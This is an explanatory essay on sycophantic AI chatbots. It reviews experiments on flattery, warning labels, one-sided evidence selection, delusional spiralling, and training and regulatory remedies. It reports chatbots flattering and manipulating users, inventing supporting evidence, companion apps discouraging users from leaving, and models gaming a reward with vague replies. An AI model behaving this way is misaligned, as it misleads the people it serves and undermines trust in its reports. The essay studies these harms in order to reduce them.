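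Randall Gordon's meta-analysis of research on ingratiation between people, *Impact of ingratiation on judgments and evaluations* (1996), found that it works better on its target than on observers. Roos Vonk (2002), in *Self-serving interpretations of flattery*, traced this largely to people's wish to think well of themselves. A friend reading over the candle seller's shoulder might wince at praise that the seller believes, but most conversations with chatbots have no onlooker.

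Sycophantic advice can even make people less extreme. An SSRN abstract quoted by Human Progress describes an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision in economics and the social sciences. The chatbot was measurably sycophantic, flattering participants and offering more reasons for what they were already inclined to do. On average, though, its advice moved their choices away from their initial leanings, contrary to what most surveyed experts had predicted.

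In the weighted-average model, the chatbot's answers to the candle seller and her brother are closer together than their own beliefs, so if both simply believe the chatbot, the gap between them shrinks from 0.6 to 0.36. An honest answer would have given them both 0.5. Flattering advice can therefore be better than no advice but still much worse than honest advice. Rathje and colleagues found that people's views moved further apart when chatbots were instructed to validate them, which corresponds to a weight on pleasing users near 1, along with a supply of one-sided facts.

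### Which check fails

Flattery could succeed because people misjudge the speaker's goodwill, because they don't test what the speaker says, or because they want to be right and don't look closely. People do misjudge goodwill, since they gave more moral trust to a chatbot that took their side and saw no bias in it. But correcting that judgment might not be enough to protect them. In one of the experiments with imagined quarrels, Cheng and colleagues told some people that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI system. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its approval swayed them just as much.

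The content check looks like the larger problem. One-sided facts moved political opinions where validation alone did not, and the novices went wrong on machine learning, a subject in which most of them probably had little pride. Where people could verify the answers, as in Carro's study, trust in the flattering chatbot fell. On this reading, the benevolence check fails partly because it relies on the same evidence as the content check. A listener who can't test a claim judges it by whether it agrees with her own beliefs, then judges the speaker by the same agreement.

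The wish to be right may affect which chatbot people choose more than what they end up believing. In the political experiments, validation made conversations enjoyable, and enjoyment affects ratings and return visits. Vonk's results suggest that validation also makes people less suspicious, at least when it comes from another person.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by using beliefs that people would rather not hold. Suppose a founder is 80 per cent sure that her shop will fail and would love to hear otherwise. If a chatbot's gloomy agreement convinces her as easily as cheerful agreement convinces an optimist, it does so because it fits what she already believes. If she asks to see the figures instead, the optimist was probably convinced because he wanted the chatbot to be right. The experiments with quarrels and politics can't settle this, because the participants were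 defending conduct they hoped was justified or opinions they were content to hold.

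## Whether knowing about the interest protects the user

The candle seller can learn from a label that a chatbot may flatter people, which the conversation hides from her. The label might change what she thinks of the chatbot, whether she returns to it, and what she believes or does about her shop. One of these can change without the others. She could trust the chatbot less and still sign the lease, because its praise had already made her surer of the plan.

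### A warning above the chat

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, measured all three outcomes in a preregistered experiment, with the analysis fixed in advance. They analysed answers from 2,610 people who had been through a quarrel like one of four described to them. Each person discussed the quarrel for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take the user's side, as Cheng and colleagues had done earlier.

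One group saw a plain chat window. The others saw a banner above the chat throughout. One version said that the chatbot was "AI, not human". Another said that it was AI and might agree with them "even when you are wrong". The longest added that such agreement had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The results are given in *d*, the gap between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much answers vary from person to person. If answers follow a bell curve, the largest effect, 0.18, means there is about a 55% chance that a randomly chosen person who had seen the warning would be less trusting than one who hadn't.

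| Compared with no banner | Plain AI notice | Flattery warning | Warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | no clear change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | no clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seems | no clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | no clear change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| How right the user feels | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
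| Readiness to repair the conflict | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The warnings' effects in the first four rows are statistically distinguishable from zero. None of the figures in the last two rows is.

The plain notice doesn't disclose what the sender gains, so it gives people little reason to discount the message. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* reports a similar result from 1,601 Americans who read AI-written arguments about policy. More than 90 per cent of those who saw a label naming an AI or a human expert as the author believed the label, but the arguments shifted support by nearly ten percentage points regardless of the label.

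The flattery warnings slightly changed people's opinion of the chatbot but did not reliably change their opinion of the quarrel. The researchers chose 0.15 as the smallest effect worth caring about, and planned to conclude that a warning didn't help only if the data ruled out an improvement that large. The data ruled this out for the longer warning's effect on readiness to repair the conflict. For how right people felt, the data are still compatible with improvements of up to 0.19 with the shorter warning and 0.20 with the longer one. The estimated effects on how right people felt, −0.08 and −0.09, are also close to the −0.11 for objectivity, so the experiment doesn't show that warnings affect perceptions of the chatbot much more than beliefs about the quarrel.

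Even so, any benefit was probably small next to the harm. Cheng and colleagues had found a gap of about one point on a seven-point scale between unwarned people whose chatbot took their side and those whose chatbot didn't. If we assume that answers had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an effect of 0.09 standard deviations would be about 0.14 points.

Everyone in the label experiment talked to a sycophantic chatbot. Without a group that had a neutral one, the researchers couldn't tell how much of the inflated trust the warnings removed, or how the same banner would affect trust in an honest chatbot, where lower trust would be a loss.

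Dan Jurafsky, a senior author of the earlier work on unwarned users, said in a statement quoted in HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) that people know chatbots flatter but don't realise that being flattered makes them more self-centred and dogmatic. The longest banner came close to telling users this and did no better than the shorter one. However, it mentioned relationships and well-being, not readers' judgment of themselves.

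### Why warnings work better against an opponent

Warnings can weaken a chatbot's influence when it argues against the user. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed housing policy or another political question with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read that language models can have motives beyond accuracy and may emphasise one side of an issue. Across its various forms, this warning cut the change in people's opinions by about 48 per cent. When the researchers pooled the results in points instead, the reduction was about two points on a 100-point scale.

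In the second experiment, some people were also told which way the chatbot would argue. This had no measurable additional effect, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. In an experiment with 2,144 people who held misconceptions about economic policy, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that a message saying ChatGPT was biased against the reader's party reduced its persuasive effect by 28 per cent. ChatGPT was correcting those misconceptions, so the warning made accurate information less persuasive.

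The difference most likely arises because a warning about an opponent gives the user a reason to keep her opinion, which she already wants to do, whereas heeding a warning about a flatterer means giving up support for it. Political subjects alone don't explain the difference. *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (Marvel and Ju, 2026) found, according to Ibrahim and colleagues, that warning labels didn't stop sycophantic chatbots from making people overconfident in political discussions. Inoculation here means preparing people for a persuasive tactic before they meet it.

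Different measurement methods may explain part of the contrast, though. Orchinik and Rand recorded each person's opinion both before and after the conversation, which makes small changes easier to detect, while the label experiment compared only answers given afterwards.

The political warning weakened the chatbot's influence without measurably lowering people's trust in generative AI. The flattery warning lowered trust in the chatbot but didn't reliably weaken its influence. A developer or regulator who judged a label by whether it made users more sceptical could therefore choose the less effective one. People's own sense of being persuaded is also an unreliable guide. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with a chatbot, found that ratings of its persuasiveness didn't track how far opinions had moved.

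### Flattery that people see through

Flattery between people can work even when the target recognises it. In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), summarised by their university, HKUST (2010), Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta gave participants a leaflet in which a department store praised their sense of fashion. The store obviously wanted their business and knew nothing about their clothes. Participants who had only five seconds for each question rated the store far more favourably than those who could take their time, which suggests that the slower group was correcting a good first impression.

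The correction didn't last. Of the participants who chose immediately between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store that hadn't flattered them, 54 per cent took the flatterer's. Of those who chose three days later, 80 per cent did. Chan and Sengupta argue that the considered judgment doesn't replace the pleasant impression and becomes harder to recall over time. Reading that the store had high prices and a limited range lowered people's considered opinion of it but not their quick one.

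These were small shopping experiments (one, at HKUST, tested 55 students). They measured how people felt about the flatterer, not whether the flattery made them think they were better dressed, so they are better evidence of whether a user returns to a chatbot than of what the user believes. Ibrahim and colleagues measured the drop in people's wish to return right after the conversation. If chatbots work the same way, that drop could fade within days.

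The banners also didn't change how understood, validated and cared for people felt. The researchers suggest that sycophancy may work through these feelings, which a label doesn't change, or that readers assume the warning applies to other people. Chan and Sengupta found that people's quick impression of the store was less favorable if they had written about one of their own good qualities before seeing the leaflet.

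### How certainty grows without better evidence

Selected evidence can mislead even a user who reasons perfectly and doesn't want flattery. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths analyze what happens when a chatbot chooses examples to fit the user's hypothesis.

Suppose the candle seller's town is either promising, in which case 60 per cent of shops like hers last, or poor, in which case 40 per cent do. She thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it is promising, but it is poor. Each story of a shop that lasted multiplies her odds that the town is promising by 60/40, or 1.5, and each story of a shop that closed divides them by 1.5. An honest chatbot that picks twenty stories at random will typically describe 8 successes and 12 failures, and her confidence that the town is promising will fall to about 44 per cent. A chatbot that picks twenty stories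 to resemble those from a promising town will typically describe 12 successes and 8 failures, and her confidence will rise to about 95 per cent.

In the general version, the user states a hypothesis *h\** with a probability equal to her belief in it. The chatbot then sends an example *d* that would be typical if *h\** were true. The chance that she receives *d* is therefore

p(*d*) = Σ p(*d* | *h\**) p(*h\**),

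summed over the hypotheses she might state. By Bayes' rule, her new belief in any hypothesis *h* is p(*d* | *h*) p(*h*) / p(*d*). To find her average belief after the reply, multiply this by p(*d*) and add up over all possible examples. The two p(*d*) terms cancel, and what remains is p(*h*), the belief she started with.

This calculation does not depend on what is true. On average, users are exactly as close to the truth after the conversation as before, but each user drifts towards certainty about something.

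A user who knew exactly how the chatbot chose its stories could correct for this completely. A story picked to match her own hypothesis is equally likely in either kind of town, so she should ignore it and stay at 80 per cent. She would avoid false confidence but still learn nothing about her town.

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction with 557 people and a guessing game. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 showed each person the sequence 2-4-6 and asked what rule it followed. The rule was that all the numbers were even. Over three rounds, people stated a rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and saw another sequence that fitted the true rule. To someone who guessed "goes up by two", a confirming chatbot might show 8-10-12 and a disconfirming one 2-8-14.

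| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

With no instructions, the chatbot behaved much like the confirming one. Most people failed to find the rule even with random sequences, but those sequences made them much less confident in wrong guesses. Batista and Griffiths hadn't planned the comparison between the random and uninstructed versions. Also, 16 per cent of the random group gave no final confidence rating, against 2 per cent of the confirming group. The difference in discovery rates between the confirming and contradicting versions could be due to chance.

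The game doesn't show that training on approval caused the chatbot's habit, since a model may treat a guess as a request for examples that fit it. The experiment also didn't warn any participants, so it shows the effect of selected evidence but not whether knowing about the selection would have helped.

### What a suspicious user can correct

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Kartik Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knows the chatbot may be sycophantic. The user wants to settle a yes-or-no question and starts out 50 per cent sure of each answer. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion, picking each answer with the probability she currently gives it. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth. In some share of rounds, it reports whatever evidence, real or invented, best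 supports the opinion she has just stated. In the rest, it reports one of the two pieces at random. The simulation counts a "catastrophic" spiral whenever she becomes 99 per cent sure of the wrong answer.

Suppose a chatbot has two independent pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of supporting the truth, and reports one that supports the user's view whenever it can. If she is right, it has supporting evidence with probability 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. If she is wrong, the probability is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. A supportive reply should therefore multiply her odds of being right by 0.84/0.64, or about 1.3, compared with 1.5 if the chatbot were honest. A contradicting reply has probability 0.16 if she is right and 0.36 if she is wrong, so it should divide her odds by 2.25, compared with 1.5 for an honest chatbot. A user who knows that the chatbot favors her view can still learn from it, mainly when it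 disagrees with her.

She can make this correction only if she knows how often the chatbot flatters. The simulated user begins by thinking every rate equally likely and estimates it from the replies. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations for each rate and compared her with a trusting user:

- A trusting user almost never spiralled with an impartial chatbot. When the chatbot flattered in every round and could invent evidence, she spiralled half the time.
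- Restricting the chatbot to true statements made spirals rarer, but they still became more common as flattery increased.
- The suspicious user spiralled much less often at every rate. With a chatbot that could invent evidence, her risk was still above that of an impartial chatbot when it flattered in 10 to 50 per cent of rounds. Beyond that, she noticed the pattern and discounted what it told her.
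- With a chatbot restricted to true statements, the suspicious user's risk was still raised at every rate from 20 per cent upwards. She was worse off than with one that invented evidence, probably because true but selected facts leave fainter traces of flattery.

The paper's title makes the suspicious user's position sound worse than it is. When a reasoner with correct assumptions about the chatbot is 99 per cent sure, she is wrong at most about one time in a hundred. In this model, that limits her catastrophic spirals to about 1 per cent of conversations, averaged over all rates of flattery, compared with up to half for the trusting user. Knowing about the interest therefore removes most of the danger in the model. Chandra and colleagues reply that small risks matter when so many people use chatbots, and quote Sam Altman's remark that 0.1 per cent of a billion users is still a million people.

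Real users lack most of what protects the simulated one. The simulated user knows how strong each piece of evidence is and exactly how the chatbot flatters, and she remembers a hundred rounds without error. Her initial guess, that on average half the replies are flattery, is also more suspicious than many people's would be. Other assumptions work against her, since she can't consult a book or another person, and nothing happens that settles the question. The chatbot also chooses its replies to please a trusting user and never adapts to a suspicious one. The researchers say the general pattern doesn't depend much on the particular numbers. Their results come from simulations, although United Nations University describes a formal mathematical proof.

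Two well-known cases suggest that suspicion is a much weaker protection in practice. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks thought he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. According to Chandra and colleagues, chat transcripts show that both men came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral into delusion.

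### Warnings, second answers and outcomes

A user who reads a general warning learns that the tendency exists, but not how much it affected the answer she is reading. If the warning leads her to discount everything the chatbot says, she also loses good advice. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that a measurably sycophantic chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings, and that its advice made their decisions more accurate where there was a correct answer. Making the chatbot more sycophantic reduced the movement. A user who ignored this chatbot because of a label would have made less accurate decisions on questions with a correct answer.

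Teaching people how to question chatbots has had limited success. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people with little chatbot experience ranked items for survival scenarios, discussed their lists with GPT-4o and then submitted final rankings. The chatbot's advice contained about one more wrong item for every four wrong items in a person's first list. Everyone watched a video that mentioned sycophancy. Half then learned to leave their assumptions out of their questions, request criticism and ask for evidence, while the others learned general prompting tips.

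After the specific training, the chatbot was less likely to copy the positions people had given their wrong items. But it repeated the wrong items about as often as before, and final rankings were no more accurate than in the other group. The study was small, and the chatbot had copied positions more often in the trained group to begin with, so some of the improvement may be regression to the mean.

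Rephrasing a statement as a question may help more than asking the chatbot to be honest. In *Ask don't tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues found that having a model turn the user's statements into questions before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. "Will a candle shop last in a town of 3,000?" gives a chatbot less to agree with than "I'm sure candles will sell here."

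The candle seller would learn more from seeing what the chatbot tells somebody who disagrees with her, such as her brother. An interface could generate the second answer automatically and show the two together. Unlike a banner, this would be evidence about her own question, so she couldn't assume that the problem affected only other people. She might still keep the answer she liked. None of the experiments above tested such a display on users.

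Outcomes can also expose a flatterer, and the useful ones are those that prove the user wrong. In the earlier calculation, one agreement raised the candle seller's suspicion that she had a pleaser only from 30 to 37 per cent. Suppose she then finds out that the opinion was false. The honest assistant would have endorsed it only 10 per cent of the time, so her suspicion should be

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.81.

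A user learns nearly as much from one mistake the chatbot endorsed as from ten agreements whose outcomes she never finds out. She only needs to remember what the chatbot said when she turned out to be wrong, not keep a tally.

She will get this evidence from the shop only once, perhaps eighteen months after borrowing £40,000. She can get it sooner by presenting a plan she knows is bad, as the Reddit user with the weak startup ideas did, and saying she is confident it will work. Judging the plan should require a forecast, as her real question does, rather than something as easy to check as a spreadsheet formula.

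## Ways to change what the assistant gains from

The candle seller can test a chatbot with a bad plan to see whether it flatters her, but the test doesn't change what the chatbot gains by flattering. The developer decides which signals train it, which version to release and how the product works. Legislators can restrict some of those decisions, while a user can only change how she asks. Most of the research concerns approval, and very little tests ways to reduce what a company gains from engagement.

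### Rating advice after the outcome

Ratings reward flattery partly because people give them before they know how the advice turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, collected the judgment after the outcome. It simulated the outcomes because real ones take time and exposing people to bad ones raises ethical problems. A language model playing a customer talked to a shopping chatbot, then bought a product or nothing. A simulator, also a language model, reported the result, for example that the television lacked the 8K resolution the customer wanted. After learning the result, the simulated customer said which of two chatbots had served it better.

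In the earlier thumbs-up example, the false forecast earned more approval than the true one if users noticed fewer than 37.5 per cent of errors. A simulation that exposed only half of the errors would still reverse this incentive, because the false forecast would then earn a thumbs-up 50 per cent of the time and the true one 60 per cent.

The simulator has no access to the conversation, so the chatbot can't raise its reward by describing the future too optimistically. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even when the simulator is inaccurate. But an inaccurate simulator could still train the chatbot to give bad advice. If it predicted that candle shops nearly always thrive, it would reward cheerful forecasts whether the founder was hopeful or gloomy.

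Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Each person had to find a product with a required feature, which only the chatbot could see. People rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, which counted as regret. The benefit score was −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid.

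| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows that a company comparing the two chatbots by immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference, and might have released the one that left customers worse off. Better training therefore doesn't help much if the company still chooses between versions by thumbs-ups.

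The method did less for sycophancy in general. On a standard test of how often a model follows a user's stated preference, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the model trained on hindsight ratings 0.667. Shopping also suits the method unusually well, because a television either has the feature or doesn't, whereas a candle shop may take eighteen months to fail, for reasons unrelated to the advice. Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of events would need more elaborate simulation.

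A developer could also ask real users what happened. Anderson and colleagues propose voluntary follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation, and training a model to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out. They have not tested either idea. A follow-up would require the company to learn what happened to the candle seller's loan. Anderson and colleagues reply that companies should collect as little data as possible, and that the alternative is to keep optimizing for engagement and retention, whose long-term effects nobody audits.

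Ratings collected later could also address engagement. A companion app could ask a user the next morning whether she was glad she had stayed to hear the secret, and count her answer instead of the extra minutes she spent. The shopping experiments didn't test this.

### Rewarding answers that stay put

A developer can also reward a chatbot for giving the answer it would have given if the user had expressed no opinion. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, built 800 sets of questions for this purpose. Each question came with two short texts that supported opposite answers. The model first answered from each text alone, then answered again while a user, claiming one of three levels of authority, insisted on one of the answers. For example, the text might report that candle shops usually close, while the user says that as an experienced retailer she knows they last.

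For factual questions, the reward was a weighted sum of five terms:

R = αR_q + βR_c + γR_p + εR_pos − δR_g.

R_p rewards answers that stay close to the one the model gave without pressure. R_c rewards answers that imply what the model concluded from the same text, and R_pos rewards siding with the text when it contradicts the user. R_g penalises hedging and agreement with the user's claim. R_q is meant to reward factual correctness, and Mohsin and colleagues drop it for matters of opinion.

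R_q is less of a fact check than its name suggests, because it uses the same formula as R_c and so compares the answer with the model's own unpressured answer. If the unpressured answer was wrong, the reward helps to preserve the error. Comparing with an answer key would avoid this, but some questions, such as the candle seller's about the next five years, don't have one.

The training reduced sycophancy in all five models. In Mistral-7B, for example, the measure of how far answers drifted under pressure fell from 0.081 to 0.049 on matters of opinion. On the tests that Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, the models' tendency to follow a user's wrong suggestion fell by up to 17 points, although the training included no such suggestions.

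In an early attempt, the models began writing short, noncommittal replies, which averaged under 60 tokens (pieces of words) by step 400. A vague reply can't contradict anything, so it avoids several penalties at once. The researchers stopped this by first fine-tuning on the unpressured answers and by penalising drift from that starting point more heavily.

Other researchers have changed the reward model itself. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes a method by Papadatos and Freedman, who trained a detector to recognise sycophancy in a reward model's internal activity and used its output to adjust the reward. Using the new reward to pick the best answer from a set of candidates made several open models less sycophantic.

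All these methods act on approval. A model can resist a user's opinion and still beg her not to leave.

### What a firmer chatbot can lose

A model that has learned to resist pressure to change its answers may also ignore good evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured both tendencies in four small open models. When a model answered correctly, a user proposed a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. When it answered wrongly, it received a note with real evidence. A good model would keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

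Before extra training, three of the models gave up 50 to 74 per cent of their correct answers under pressure, and Qwen3-8B gave up 17 per cent. All four corrected 54 to 64 per cent of their mistakes when shown evidence, but fewer when the same evidence came as the user's own claim.

Ma and colleagues then trained the models to resist pressure. On a fact-checking task, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of giving in fell by 33 points, but its rate of correcting mistakes from evidence fell by 54 points. Training the same model on both skills together cut its rate of giving in on this task by 26 points without reducing correction. Across four models and four sets of questions, though, joint training failed to improve both skills in 7 of 16 combinations. The researchers also found that the two behaviours depend on many of the same internal components. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad similarly found that disabling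 deference to users made models less willing to accept correct information.

If a candle seller told an over-trained chatbot that two coachloads of tourists stop outside her shop every day, it might stick to its gloomy forecast as firmly as if she had only said "I'm sure".

Overcorrection may already affect commercial models. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, had 106 models answer only yes or no to questions about 20 personal decisions, half of them matters of taste, such as naming a cat. The models agreed that Luna was the better name 48 per cent of the time when the user asked a plain question, and 41 per cent when the user said "Luna is the better choice, right?" In most of the model families, older releases agreed at least as often with "right?" as with the plain question, while newer ones agreed less often. Claude Opus 4.6 was 42 points less likely to agree with "right?"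 than with the plain question.

The resistance seems limited to one way of seeking agreement. When the user said "I've settled on Luna" and then asked, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Parikh's test doesn't distinguish a "no" from a refusal to choose between two names, or show why newer models behave this way. If a developer had trained a model against phrases like "right?", anyone who tested it with those phrases would wrongly conclude that the problem was fixed.

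### What it takes for a test to stop a launch

A sycophancy score restrains a company only if some score would prevent a release. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had used its tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. That May it promised to let behaviour problems stop a release, which was an improvement, but it gave no threshold. The GPT-5 system card reported sycophancy scores but gave no threshold either, so outsiders can't tell from these documents how much flattery would block a release.

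A usable rule would need a limit set before the results come in, and enough test conversations to detect a breach. Suppose the current version abandons a correct answer under pressure in 10 per cent of conversations, and the developer wants to stop any version that does so in 12 per cent. To catch such a version 80 per cent of the time, while wrongly stopping an equally good one only 5 per cent of the time, the number of conversations needed with each version is about

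6.18 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.02² ≈ 3,000,

where 6.18 comes from the two chosen error rates. A few staff members chatting for a week would miss a change of this size, even though a product with hundreds of millions of users would multiply it enormously.

The wording of the tests matters as much as their number. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) gave nine open models eight versions of the same social situations. Models tended to side with the user more often when she sought reassurance or expressed distress. Some models scored moderately on the neutral version but changed their judgments substantially between versions, so a test with a single wording would have understated the problem. Parikh recommends changing the test phrases with each release so that a developer can't pass by training on an earlier test.

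The rule should also limit stubbornness. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) distinguished between changes from right to wrong and changes from wrong to right. Among the 14 open models tested, larger ones were better at resisting a user's mistakes but no better at recovering from their own. A developer could block any version that gives in more often, or learns less from evidence, than the previous one.

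A company can apply a strict sycophancy test and still reward engagement if, when two candidate models pass, it releases the one that brings more people back each day. To avoid this, the company would have to leave return visits out of the comparison, or count them only when users later say the visits were worthwhile. OpenAI promised neither in its public account of its 2025 process.

### Changing the product

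Some remedies change what surrounds the model without changing the model itself. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, whose rewriting method came up earlier, started with 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each into matching statements of increasing certainty. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to the questions and statements, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored all the replies for sycophancy. Replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher than replies to questions, which scored close to zero.

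Dubois and colleagues then tried several remedies on the statements. Direct replies scored 1.13 on their statistical scale, where lower means less sycophantic. Instructing the model not to be sycophantic lowered the score to 0.51, and having it rephrase the statement as a question before answering lowered it to 0.16. When a separate model did the rephrasing, so that the answering model saw only the question, the score fell to −0.55. A developer could add this two-model setup to a product without retraining either model. The scores come from AI judges and don't measure accuracy, so the less sycophantic replies might not be more correct.

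Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. Users would choose between a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them and a coach that challenges them. The company would have to say whether each mode optimizes for engagement, immediate satisfaction or later outcomes. A mode trained for long-term well-being could address the interests in both approval and engagement. It would also detect patterns over time, such as someone asking for the same reassurance every night, and might slow the conversation or ask whether the user wanted a different mode.

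Critics might say that a coach imposes its maker's idea of a good life. Anderson and colleagues answer that users would choose the mode and could overrule it, but admit that labels and default settings can still steer people. A bigger problem may be that too few people would choose the coach, since most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' blind comparison preferred the sycophantic chatbot. The people who most need a challenge may also be the least likely to choose it.

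Ibrahim and colleagues suggest a gentler alternative, in which the chatbot asks the user questions before giving an opinion. It might ask the candle seller how many customers she expects in February and what she will do if half of them come. She could then find the weakness in her plan herself, which might annoy her less than being told. No experiment has yet compared how this style and ordinary advice affect the harms of sycophancy.

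### What the law can reach

Lawmakers have mostly required notices. California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it human. Operators must also have a protocol for suicidal content and, every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for suicidal users, and regular notices telling all users that they aren't talking to a human. In the label experiment, a plain notice like this had no detectable effect on trust or on people's view of their quarrel.

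Other proposals target design. New York's Senate bill S9051B, which Ibrahim and colleagues cite, would prohibit AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors. An early version of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps against encouraging more use, but the final law left this out. China's rules on human-like interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. An earlier draft forbade providers from making inducing dependence a design goal and barred services that offer emotional companionship from obstructing users who want to leave.

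Some of these requirements are easier for outsiders to check than others. Anyone can look for a notice in an app, and researchers can count messages urging users to stay, as De Freitas and colleagues did. A ban on a design goal is harder to enforce, because long conversations could result from a company aiming for dependence or from users enjoying the app. Inspectors would need the reward definitions, the measures used to compare versions and the memos explaining why the company chose one version over another. Even then, a company could defend return visits as a sign of quality, as OpenAI did. A law might work better if it banned the use of particular measures in training or release decisions, since an auditor with access to the records could check that.

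### What a user can do

The simplest advice is to ask a question without revealing the answer you want. Noshin and colleagues quote a Reddit user who asks about the benefits and drawbacks of a food, so that the chatbot "can't predict what you want to hear". Dubois's and Parikh's experiments both support this. In "I've settled on the candle shop. Is it a good idea?", the first sentence gives away the answer she wants, so she should leave it out.

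Sounding unsure is a less reliable way to reduce agreement. In Seo and colleagues' factual questions, a user who was "not very sure" of an answer swayed models less than any other kind of user. In Parikh's personal decisions, a tentative "maybe?" drew 27 points more agreement than "right?" The kind of question may explain the difference, since a model can reasonably agree that either of two cat names might be better. A question about a business plan falls somewhere between the two kinds, so a user asking one would do better to leave out how confident she is than to feign doubt.

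Another tip is to present one's own work as a stranger's. This has some support, because the assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested in 2023 judged an argument more favourably when the user claimed to like it. But an opinion can still sway a model when it is credited to someone else. When Dubois and colleagues had models reword "I believe" as "the user believes", sycophancy fell only slightly, and by less than with a plain instruction against it. In Seo and colleagues' tests, a wrong answer credited to an unnamed expert lowered accuracy by 16 points. Crediting it to ChatGPT had a smaller effect, as models seem to give less weight to other AI systems. Including the model in the opinion had the worst effect, with "We think the answer is X" cutting accuracy from 57 to 28 per cent when X was wrong. The candle seller should therefore submit the plan without praising it or saying that her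 accountant likes it.

Asking for criticism has produced mixed results. Huang and colleagues found that models tended to side less with a user who said others thought she might be wrong, or who asked for an independent judgment. *SWAY* (2026), which tested six models on moral judgments, preferences and debates, found that an explicit instruction against sycophancy can increase it. Some Reddit users ask "What am I overlooking?", which at least gives the chatbot a task other than agreeing. However, a chatbot asked to argue against a plan will probably do so just as readily whether the plan is good or bad. The candle seller could ask for the case against both her shop and an established one she knows is doing well, then see which objections apply only to hers.

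These habits can make an answer less biased, but they don't reduce what a companion app gains from keeping her talking. If the app answers her goodbye by hinting at a secret, rephrasing won't help, and she has to close the app.
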